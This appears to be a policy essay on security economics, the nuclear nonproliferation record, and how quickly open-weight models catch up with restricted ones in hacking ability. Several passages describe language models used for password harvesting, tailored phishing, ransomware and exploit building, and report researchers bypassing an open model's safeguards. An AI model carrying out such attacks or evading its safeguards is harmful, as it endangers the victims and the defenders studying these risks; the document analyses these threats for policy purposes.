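A company that loses its customers' data pays only part of the cost of the breach. Suppose the breach in the Gordon–Loeb example would cost outsiders $900 million on top of the company's own $100 million. Counting everyone's losses, the best amount to spend on security is about $21.4 million, which leaves a 2.2% chance of a breach. But the company counts only its own loss, so it still spends $6.1 million and leaves a 7% chance. This saves it about $15 million on security and adds about $43 million to outsiders' expected losses.

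Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities may lead private companies to underinvest in security even when they act rationally. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models a second cause of underinvestment, clients' inability to see how much a company spends on protecting them. It finds that a regulator could correct the problem by setting a minimum level of security or by making companies bear their clients' losses. But companies may do no more than the minimum. In simulations of a planned Japanese rating system, Kanai and Matsuura found that generous subsidies for the basic rating could weaken companies' incentive to aim for a higher one.

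AI developers are in a similar position. A developer whose model is stolen loses some of its lead over competitors, but the people harmed by the thief's use of the model bear the rest of the loss. Even a developer that follows the Gordon–Loeb formula will therefore spend too little on protecting its model, unless a law, a contract or its own conscience makes it count those people's losses. The 37% ceiling should be calculated from everyone's losses, which would be enormous for some capabilities, so it does not justify low spending.

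### Attackers who do not need a profit

Costs affect attackers both when they obtain an AI capability and when they use it. Criminals who use a model to defraud the public still have to earn more from their victims than they spend on them, so the argument about dogs' names applies. It applies much less to stealing the model. The thief does not have to search millions of people for a good target, because everyone knows which companies have the leading models. One success may also be worth a great deal. If training a comparable model would cost $78 million, the reported figure for GPT-4, a thief who needs one could spend tens of millions on the theft and still save money. And if several companies hold equally capable models, the thief can choose the one with the worst security, so the outcome does depend on the weakest point.

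Some attackers also have goals other than money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers attacks on AI systems that many financial firms share. A criminal seeking profit will usually prefer smaller, easier targets, but a state preparing to disrupt a rival's economy is almost indifferent to cost, and some attackers want disruption for its own sake. The paper concludes that higher costs reduce the bulk of attacks but not the most damaging ones, because the attackers behind those would choose the shared system whatever the cost.

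This conclusion assumes that at least one attacker has both the motive and the means. That is reasonable for states, but less so for terrorists, who may have the motive but lack the money. The paper's point about evidence is harder to dispute. Past cyberattacks were mostly criminal and caused no lasting damage to the financial system. Researchers can't learn much from them about attackers with other aims, however many attacks they collect, including Symantec's two million.

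Stronger defences may even give the remaining attackers a reason to be more inventive. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a mathematical study of attacks on future mobile networks, proves that better defences can only shrink the set of attackers for whom the known routes are worthwhile. But it also shows that closing the known routes makes an unknown one more valuable. If the most capable group can gain $10 million by a known route or $12 million by a new one, it will spend up to $2 million on developing the new one. If better security cuts the gain from the known route to $3 million, most attackers will give up, but this group will spend up to $9 million on developing a route that nobody has defended against.

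### When AI makes attacks cheap

The high cost of attacks protects careless users, but AI is lowering that cost. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users may be cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but it is not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers have mostly ignored unpopular software. They have also had to choose between treating millions of people alike and studying a few closely. A language model that can read victims' files makes it possible to study millions of people closely.

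The researchers tested this on half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and the language model $60 to $100, so the language model was worth the extra money only if each password was worth more than about 40 cents. Carlini and colleagues expected falling prices to make such attacks profitable eventually.

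Later work suggests that this is happening. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured the cost of having a model write fraudulent emails tailored to individuals from their public social media posts. Each email cost between $0.002 and $0.004 in a typical setting and less than a cent in the most expensive one. At the typical rate, a million emails would cost a few thousand dollars to write. A dog's name is the kind of detail that people post. The attacker still has to gather the posts, get past spam filters and turn any access into cash, so the whole fraud costs more than the writing, but the labour cost that once made such attacks unprofitable has almost disappeared.

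Extortion is changing in a similar way. Criminals who encrypt a victim's files and demand a ransom have tended to target large organisations, and *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) reports that the average payment had passed $2 million. The paper describes a prototype in which a language model ran an entire attack for about $0.70, which could make much smaller victims profitable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that many companies with old software and few security staff had neglected their defences because attackers had no reason to target them. That may have been reasonable when attacks cost more, but it becomes riskier as they get cheaper.

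It is no longer safe to assume that language models will do little for the most sophisticated attackers. Carlini and colleagues thought so in 2025 because human experts were still better at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could also turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks, and that this was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting access to it. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites an earlier RAND finding that a working exploit took a median of 22 days to develop. Axios reported in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) that Mythos had reduced the work from weeks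 to hours for newly disclosed flaws.

Some attacks are still expensive. Complete attacks on modern phones and browsers have sold for millions of dollars, and *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that prices rose as manufacturers improved their security. It argues that finding many possible flaws will not bring the price of a reliable attack down to the cost of running a model. But Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that as the cost of an exploit approaches zero, their work-averse attacker becomes the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory. This had begun to happen with the two Internet Explorer exploits.

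Defenders can respond by limiting how long each attack lasts. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates how a defender should divide spending between finding flaws and repairing the damage. At the lowest attack cost in the model, all the additional money should go to faster repair. This cuts the expected time under an attacker's control by 62% and the defender's total costs by 38%, compared with a defender who could only get better at finding flaws.

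Restricting access to a capable model can keep attackers' costs from falling as far as they otherwise would. How well this works against criminals depends on whether they pay once or repeatedly. Suppose a gang expects to make $500 from each attack, before the cost of access. If it buys a stolen copy of the model for $100,000, it recovers the money after 200 attacks, and every later attack is profit. If it instead uses a hosted model, and the provider closes its account after every ten attacks, it might pay $10,000 for each replacement. Access then costs $1,000 per attack, and the gang loses money however many attacks it makes. Herley makes the same point about spam, where even a small charge per message would ruin a business that depends on sending millions.

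### Who gives up, and who only slows down

A higher cost stops attackers who would no longer gain from the attack or cannot raise the money. Opportunists are the first to stop, because they have little money and often no firm plan. Criminals who target many people at once stop when the cost exceeds what they expect to earn, and some will turn to older tools or other crimes. A gang with a very profitable use for the capability will pay the higher cost.

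A cost barrier works best when every user has to overcome it separately, so resale weakens it for both groups. In the Russian market, criminals could rent a kit of ready-made exploits for an average of about $700 because the seller spread the cost of development over many customers. Similarly, if one gang pays $2 million for a stolen model and sells access to 1,000 others at $3,000 each, those others need only $3,000 to use it.

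Terrorists do not need an attack to pay for itself, so reducing their profits does not stop them, but their budgets do limit them. On RAND's scale, a well-resourced terrorist group can spend up to $1 million on an operation. A barrier that costs $5 million to overcome would keep such a group out until the cost fell or a sponsor covered it. AI is quickly lowering the cost of attacks, so a barrier that is high enough this year may be too low next year.

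The most capable states can spend up to $1 billion on a top-priority operation, so money rarely stops them. But they have a limited number of expert hackers and may fear sanctions or retaliation if they are caught. A harder target occupies more of those hackers for longer and increases the risk of exposure. That may persuade a state with only a mild interest in the model to look elsewhere, but it will only delay a state that badly wants the model.

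## What did controls on nuclear technology achieve?

Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and several countries have got around the controls. Specialists still disagree about how much the controls achieved. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, gives the standard defence, which is that export controls "cannot completely block such proliferation" but make a weapons programme more difficult and expensive, and so give other measures time to work.

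The Office expected the benefit of controls to depend on the weapon, the skill of the country seeking it and the quality of enforcement, and thought that controls would sometimes do little. Cooperation between suppliers mattered most, because very few of the relevant technologies came only from the United States. A buyer refused by one country could go to another, so the Office favoured a shared computer network for suppliers to tell one another which licences they had refused. It also conceded that both the benefits of controls and their costs, which fall mainly on exporting companies, are hard to measure.

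A country needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium to build a nuclear bomb. Enrichment raises the share of the rare form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. Countries usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing also serve civilian nuclear power, so a seller can supply the technology without openly helping to build a weapon.

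Three institutions try to prevent this. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear power in return. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, coordinates what its members sell.

### Later projects did worse

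Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 17 "dedicated" weapons projects, meaning those that a country's top leaders had clearly committed to.

| Projects begun | Number | Produced a weapon | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
| Since 1970 | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The number of projects is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If the starting date made no difference, all seven early projects would be among the ten successes less than 1% of the time.

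No new state has got the bomb since Hymans's count. He put the number of states that have ever had it at ten, and *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe's later book on the nuclear trade, gives the same total. Hymans left the outcome of one project open, Iran's, which began in the mid-1980s. If Iran built a bomb now, the success rate for the later projects would rise to four in ten, and the average time to a bomb would rise to about 23 years. But the success rate depends heavily on what counts as trying. Gheorghe writes of more than 30 states that sought the bomb, nearly twice as many as Hymans counts.

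The slowdown is surprising, because building a bomb should have become easier. Most of the scientific secrets of the first projects had come out, and a black market sold sensitive equipment. Hymans attributes little of the slowdown to controls. Inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, yet projects were already struggling in the 1970s and 1980s. The IAEA and Western intelligence services missed Iraq's huge secret project until they found it by chance at the end of the 1991 Gulf War. Poverty does not explain the failures either, because countries whose projects failed had a higher average income per person when they started ($5,520) than those that succeeded ($3,773).

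Hymans blames bad management. A weapons project needs scientists and engineers who can make technical decisions on technical grounds. Leaders find it hard to interfere in countries with strong, independent bureaucracies, but easy in countries where they govern through personal loyalty. There, the more a ruler wants the bomb, the more he interferes. Most early projects were in countries of the first type, and most later ones were in countries of the second.

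China was poor and in turmoil but tested a bomb in 1964, after nine years, so it looks like a counterexample. Hymans credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who protected the experts from politics. Nie finished three years ahead of schedule. If he had only kept to the schedule, the project would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which sent many of China's leading nuclear scientists to work on farms.

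Libya provides the clearest evidence for Hymans's argument. In 1997 it bought a complete kit for a centrifuge plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had stolen centrifuge designs in the Netherlands. It also received blueprints for a bomb. When Libya gave up its programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. Export controls cannot explain why it went unused, because Libya had already got past them.

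Iraq's failure is harder to assign to one cause. Hymans describes distrustful leaders who wore down their scientists' morale, but also a project that depended on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers. Controls that stop reputable companies from selling make a buyer more likely to end up with such suppliers. Bad management can also make controls more effective, since a project that cannot buy a part needs good engineers to work around it. Iraq spent about $1 billion and made no highly enriched uranium, but that outcome alone does not show whether bad management or export controls were responsible.

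### When sellers stopped competing

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019, *International Security*) gives controls much more credit. Gheorghe argues that buyers do well when sellers compete, because a seller who insists on strict conditions loses the contract. If the great powers can organise the sellers into a cartel with common rules, buyers can no longer get looser conditions by turning to another seller. Great powers find it easier to organise such a cartel when they are few and their rivalry is mild.

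India took advantage of competition between supplier countries in the 1950s. In 1955, while the United States was arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, the head of India's nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow. Indian officials left the Americans uncertain about the result and later told them what the Soviet Union could offer. They also used France's interest to get a better reactor design from Britain, on better terms. India refused to put its imported facilities under international inspection. A reactor from Canada and reprocessing technology from the United States were essential for producing the plutonium in India's first nuclear test, in 1974.

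That test led the United States and the Soviet Union to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines of January 1976, the group told members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that had none. South Korea was one of the first countries affected by the new policy. Worried that American troops would leave, its government had tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States persuaded France to withdraw its offer in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. American analysts had estimated that South Korea could have a bomb within ten years. Its government began to back down in January 1976 and had abandoned the effort by 1981.

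The wider record fits this account. Gheorghe identified the supplier of each of the world's roughly 1,700 research reactors, power reactors, and enrichment or reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology fell sharply after the cartel formed. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one (North Korea) between 1991 and 2014, while South Africa gave its weapons up.

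The United States and the Soviet Union ran this cartel together for the rest of the Cold War, despite being rivals. Andrew Coe's explanation is that if the United States had let its allies have the bomb, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019, *Roundtable XI-9*). Neither would have gained much of an advantage, and both would have lost influence over their allies, so each did better by holding back as long as the other did too.

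Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, offers other explanations for the same trends. Treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew stronger over the same decades, regardless of the balance of power. Suppliers also had to learn which technologies were safe to share, and they learned from India's test. If this learning explains their restraint, the restraint may still have kept the bomb from some buyers, and Early and Gheorghe disagree only about its cause. Restraint deserves less credit if norms made fewer countries want the bomb, and the number of countries seeking a bomb, or the means to build one quickly, did fall after the 1970s. Early thinks the next 10 to 20 years could settle the matter, because only Gheorghe's theory predicts that nuclear weapons will spread faster as the number of great powers grows.

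### Does foreign help speed up a weapons project?

Export controls can delay a project only if the help they block would have sped it up. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that such help matters a great deal. According to a summary of his case by the think tank Carnegie (2010), states are especially worrying suppliers because they have resources and expertise and can undermine export controls. Kroenig found at least 14 transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002.

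In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery tests the idea on the Khan network, where it should be most likely to hold. Khan's stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a centrifuge that the European company had already abandoned. They came without tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that people gain by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Khan also had no record of why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions.

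Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine and dropped it for Khan's. The new design took six years to complete, while countries that developed a simple centrifuge on their own took two years on average. Iran and Libya ran into the same difficulties. Because all the buyers used the same parts, intelligence agencies also knew what to look for. By 2000, the United States and Britain knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship whose cargo they had tracked from the factory. Montgomery concludes that the spread of Khan's technology slowed nuclear proliferation.

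That conclusion may go too far. Pakistan did get the bomb, and one country's six years is weak evidence against an average from other countries, which may have had better engineers or more money. India's experience also supports Kroenig. It received working facilities from governments and companies that wanted its business, whereas Khan's customers received flawed drawings and parts that were used or broken. Foreign help seems to be worth much more when the supplier wants the buyer to succeed and can teach it how to do so. Controls that stop open sales may therefore cause a long delay even if a black market survives.

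North Korea is a difficult case for both sides. Gheorghe writes that Pakistani enrichment technology enabled it to become a nuclear power, and counts this as evidence that the cartel worked, since North Korea had to find a supplier outside it. But Montgomery notes that North Korea used plutonium in its first test, in 2006, so the Pakistani technology did not bring that test forward.

### The programmes that never began

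Export controls restrict access to the technology needed to build a nuclear bomb, while sanctions punish a country for trying to build one. In Nicholas Miller's data, as Saunders and colleagues report, sanctions stopped only 3 of 22 programmes that had already started. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure leaves out the main effect of sanctions, which is to deter governments from starting a programme. New laws in the late 1970s made the American threat of sanctions credible, giving governments that depended heavily on the United States good reason not to start one. After that, the governments that did start programmes were mainly isolated ones, which had the least to lose from sanctions.

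In the invented example below, 20 governments want a bomb and would all start a programme if there were no threat of sanctions.

| Governments | Number | Never start because of the threat | Start, but stop under sanctions | Start and carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on trade with the punishing country | 15 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Isolated | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Sanctions prevented or ended 14 of 20 programmes, or 70%. An observer who looks only at the eight programmes that started sees two that stopped, and concludes that sanctions work 25% of the time. If the threat of sanctions deterred all 15 dependent governments, only the five isolated ones would start programmes, and none would stop. The apparent success rate would fall to zero even though the policy had become more effective. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the threat determines which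 cases the observer sees.

The cases of South Korea and Taiwan support this explanation. Both started their programmes before the laws of the 1970s, so neither expected sanctions, and both gave in.

People can also use a selection effect to excuse any policy that seems to fail. If the 12 governments that never started had not wanted a bomb, the visible record would be identical, but sanctions would have stopped only two programmes out of eight. Hymans thinks that most governments do not want nuclear weapons, because the weapons are useless for almost all military purposes.

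Miller therefore needs evidence about countries that never started a programme. Using statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, Miller finds that those most dependent on the United States became less likely to start one once the threat was credible. The pattern is similar after accounting for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is better evidence than a general decline in nuclear programmes, which any policy of the period might have caused.

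The effect of sanctions is hard to separate from everything else that changed in the 1970s. Saunders and colleagues note that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared at almost the same time. South Korea counts as a success for both the supplier cartel Gheorghe describes and the sanctions Miller describes, because the United States pressured South Korea's suppliers and threatened to cut off its nuclear trade with the country in the same months. Bell (2023) adds other American policies, including cooperation with the Soviet Union and influence over other countries' civilian nuclear programmes. Together these measures probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

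### Could most countries build a centrifuge anyway?

The most serious challenge to supply-side controls comes from Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s-era centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could realistically cover.

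Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, says that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal people and technical resources, which Kemp thought many or most developing countries could now match. Access to technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, as countries' own industries improved while the centrifuge stayed the same. According to MIT News, Kemp found that existing policies would not have prevented the centrifuge programmes of the past. A secret centrifuge plant is also extremely hard to detect, so other governments may not learn of it in time to respond.

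Kemp argues that if a country can make a simple centrifuge from ordinary materials, banning sales of advanced ones adds little to the time it needs to produce enriched uranium. Kemp would therefore put more effort into addressing the reasons governments want the bomb. South Korea's programme began when it feared losing American protection, and India moved towards a bomb mainly because China had tested one. Export controls do nothing about such fears, but a credible alliance might. Montgomery names Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany as countries that only explored the idea of building a bomb, apparently because they had no strong reason to go further.

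Few countries have taken the simple route lately. Pakistan gave up its own simple design for Khan's, and Iran and Libya bought from Khan too. Looking for a shortcut exposed them to controls, spies and bad suppliers. But controls that rely on countries making this mistake are fragile, especially now that Kemp and Montgomery have publicly explained why it is a mistake. Controls also do less as countries become more capable, so the delay they caused in 1976 is a poor guide to the delay they would cause today.

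Restrictions can also backfire. Hymans describes how Yugoslavia sent young scientists to Western laboratories while its leader wanted a bomb. Many learned to dislike nuclear weapons or found better careers abroad, and thousands of scientists and engineers left the country. If Western laboratories had shut them out, more might have stayed to work on the weapon. Montgomery adds that banning a technology can show others that it is valuable, while selling it can make the buyer dependent on the seller and easier to watch.

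### What carries over to AI

Software has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Each bomb needs its own supply, which takes a large plant and years of work to produce, whereas one holder of a model's weights can supply everyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could work despite a few sellers outside it, because each sale reached only one buyer. If a group of AI developers agreed to withhold a capability, a single rival that published equally capable weights would defeat the agreement.

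Bad management offers less protection against the spread of AI too. Libya could buy a centrifuge plant but could not assemble it, whereas a stolen model is already trained. Hymans's evidence also comes from 17 governments with giant bureaucracies, so it is a poor guide to criminals, who can work in small groups or alone.

Tacit knowledge still matters for research methods and for the physical part of making a weapon. An engineer who steals a description of a training method may not know which details are essential or how to fix a run that goes wrong. Someone who gets a model's advice on growing a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work. Montgomery expects digital technologies in general to be easy to obtain but hard to put to use. That barrier is likely to weaken as models get better at solving practical problems because, unlike Khan's customers, a user can describe a failed experiment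 to a model and ask what to change.

Chips are the closest thing AI has to a controllable material. Only very advanced factories can make them, and the United States restricts their export. But they also have ordinary commercial uses, and buyers can reuse them. Kemp found that controls on centrifuges became less effective over decades even though the technology hardly changed. Controls on chips could weaken much faster, since better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, rejects nonproliferation as a model for dealing with AI misuse, largely because capabilities become cheaper so quickly.

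Cooperation between rivals carries over better to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted nuclear sales together because each expected the other to match any loosening. Two countries with leading AI models could reason the same way about capabilities that would help terrorists attack both of them. An agreement between them would have to cover publication as well as sales, and would be harder to keep if many countries had such models.

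Whether deterrence works depends on its target. The sanctions Miller studied worked on governments that had a lot to lose and could not easily hide their identity. An AI company that relies on foreign chips or customers is in a similar position, but a person using a false name and a stolen credit card is not.

The selection effect applies to both nuclear and AI controls. A developer's records of thefts, jailbreaks and fraudulent accounts cover only people who tried, so a high success rate among them does not prove that a control is useless. But the developer also cannot assume that the control deterred many others. It could borrow Miller's method and introduce identity checks for some customers before the rest. If attempted misuse fell more among the customers who faced the checks, and did not move elsewhere, that would be evidence that the checks had deterred some people.

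## How long do restrictions on AI hold?

Historians of nuclear weapons can only guess when a country would have got the bomb if suppliers had sold freely. The spread of an AI capability is easier to date, because researchers can give the same tests to open-weight models and to closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. If an open model published in August matches the best closed model from March of that year, the lag is five months. Most recent estimates fall between two and ten months. These estimates measure how soon a capability becomes freely available, but it is harder to tell how much of the lag a restriction adds, because rivals would need time to catch up even without it.

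### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into an index of general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

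The length of the lag depends heavily on how "clearly" is defined. Test scores are partly luck, so the researchers recalculated the index many times, each time on a random sample of the results. They treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably a little worse can meet that standard. When the researchers instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

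General ability is a rough guide to dangerous ability, so Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking directly. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from some that a data analyst could do to others that require more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier.

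The testers also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives less weight to the network exercises because it has few of them and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

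Epoch's October 2026 estimate put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. The lag looks longer than before mostly because Epoch measured it up to October, whereas AISI measures it up to the open model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, between OpenAI's closed models GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Those models were about seven and six months old by mid-October, but only about five and four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so AISI's method would have given a lag of four to five months. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

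The best open model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model and was 93 days behind. The average lag over every day, which Epoch uses, will therefore be longer than the average over release days.

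### Why the estimates differ

The lag varies with the ability tested, even for a single model. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in general ability. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model released six months earlier in general ability, but to one released four months earlier in hacking. The four-month gap agrees with AISI's result on short tasks. The table lists CAISI's figures for general ability beside AISI's for hacking.

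| Open model | General ability | Short hacking tasks | Attack on a simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

The results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 varied even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the leading American models in tests of front-end coding, which means programming the parts of a website that visitors see. A week later, a joint evaluation by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it far behind in hacking. It reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved turning a software flaw into an attack, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The coding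 results would have been little help to someone deciding whether to restrict hacking ability.

A rival AI model may catch up with a leading one at some hacking skills while still lagging at others. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. At building attacks from flaws, which is the more dangerous skill, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

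Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. Epoch notes evidence that open models do worse on private tests, whose questions outsiders cannot see, plausibly because their developers work harder at the public ones. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so. Open models trailed by eight to ten months on private benchmarks and by four to six months on public ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact of testing, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models on a third party's servers, where a faulty set-up can make a model perform slightly worse. But if tuning is the main reason for the difference, the longer lag is the better guide to what an attacker could do with an open model on a task that no benchmark covers.

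Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks to compare models over several years, because each benchmark suits models from a particular era. Recent models all score close to 100% on an old, easy test, so the lag seems to vanish, while old models all score close to zero on a new, hard one.

It is difficult to say whether open models are catching up, because Epoch's estimate of their general lag rose from three months to four, while AISI's estimate of their lag in hacking fell. A lag of the same length can also represent more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, less than its predecessors, but added that "the months are denser now".

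Some researchers measure a model's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. The Decoder reports a study by Lyptus Research which found that the length of hacking tasks leading models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models also trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, so the best closed models could handle tasks twice as long. Over the whole period since 2019, the study found a slower doubling time of 9.8 months, at which the same lag would mean tasks only 1.5 times as long. For general tasks, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lagged by about 4.4 months and that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

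### Models the public has not seen

Most of these estimates measure the lag from the date a developer releases a closed model to the public, but the capability may have existed for months by then. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the capability was out of the public's reach for seven. Epoch cites unreleased models as one reason its figure may be too low, since leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Raschka makes the same point about private models.

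The clearest case so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted because of its hacking ability. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, could also build complete attacks without human help. The researchers got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch's scores broadly support their findings. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index and Mythos Preview scored 165, so the open model had most of the ability but not all of it. The restriction therefore kept this kind of ability out of open models for about five months, and Mythos Preview's full ability out of them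 for somewhat longer. Any time that Anthropic had the model before April would add to both periods.

The lag can also be shorter than it looks, because Chinese developers, too, have models they have not yet published. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai was limiting GLM-5.3 to selected security partners. By 17 September, CAISI described it as an open-weight model. So for up to five weeks, Z.ai and its partners had a capability that the public did not. The public lag is therefore a poor guide to when a foreign company, or a government that works with it, obtains a capability.

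No one can measure a lag until it has ended. When AISI published its estimate of four to seven months, it warned that the estimate did not predict how soon open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating them within the usual time, but the next jump may be slower or faster to copy.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

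A capability can spread quickly without the leading developers losing their lead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains that a dollar of training buys more every year because chips get cheaper and training methods get better. This has an access effect, in which a fixed level of ability costs less over time, so more people can afford to train a model that has it. It also has a performance effect, in which anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year. The leaders' models improve too, so they can stay ahead even as everyone else reaches their earlier level.

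The cost of training an AI system to a given level of performance can fall steeply. Training a program to recognise the contents of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year.

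Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls sixfold a year. After t years it costs $1 billion ÷ 6^t. The cost reaches $1 million when 6^t = 1,000, so t = ln 1,000 ÷ ln 6, or about 3.9 years. The table shows the wait for other budgets and for a slower fall in cost.

| Training budget | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year | Wait if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
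| $500 million | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
| $100 million | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| $10 million | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| $1 million | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

If the sixfold annual fall in training costs came from better methods alone, cheaper chips would speed it up. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, which would cut the wait for a developer with a $1 million budget from 3.9 years to 3.2. After 3.9 years of the sixfold fall, a developer still spending $1 billion would have a model that would cost $1 trillion to train with today's methods.

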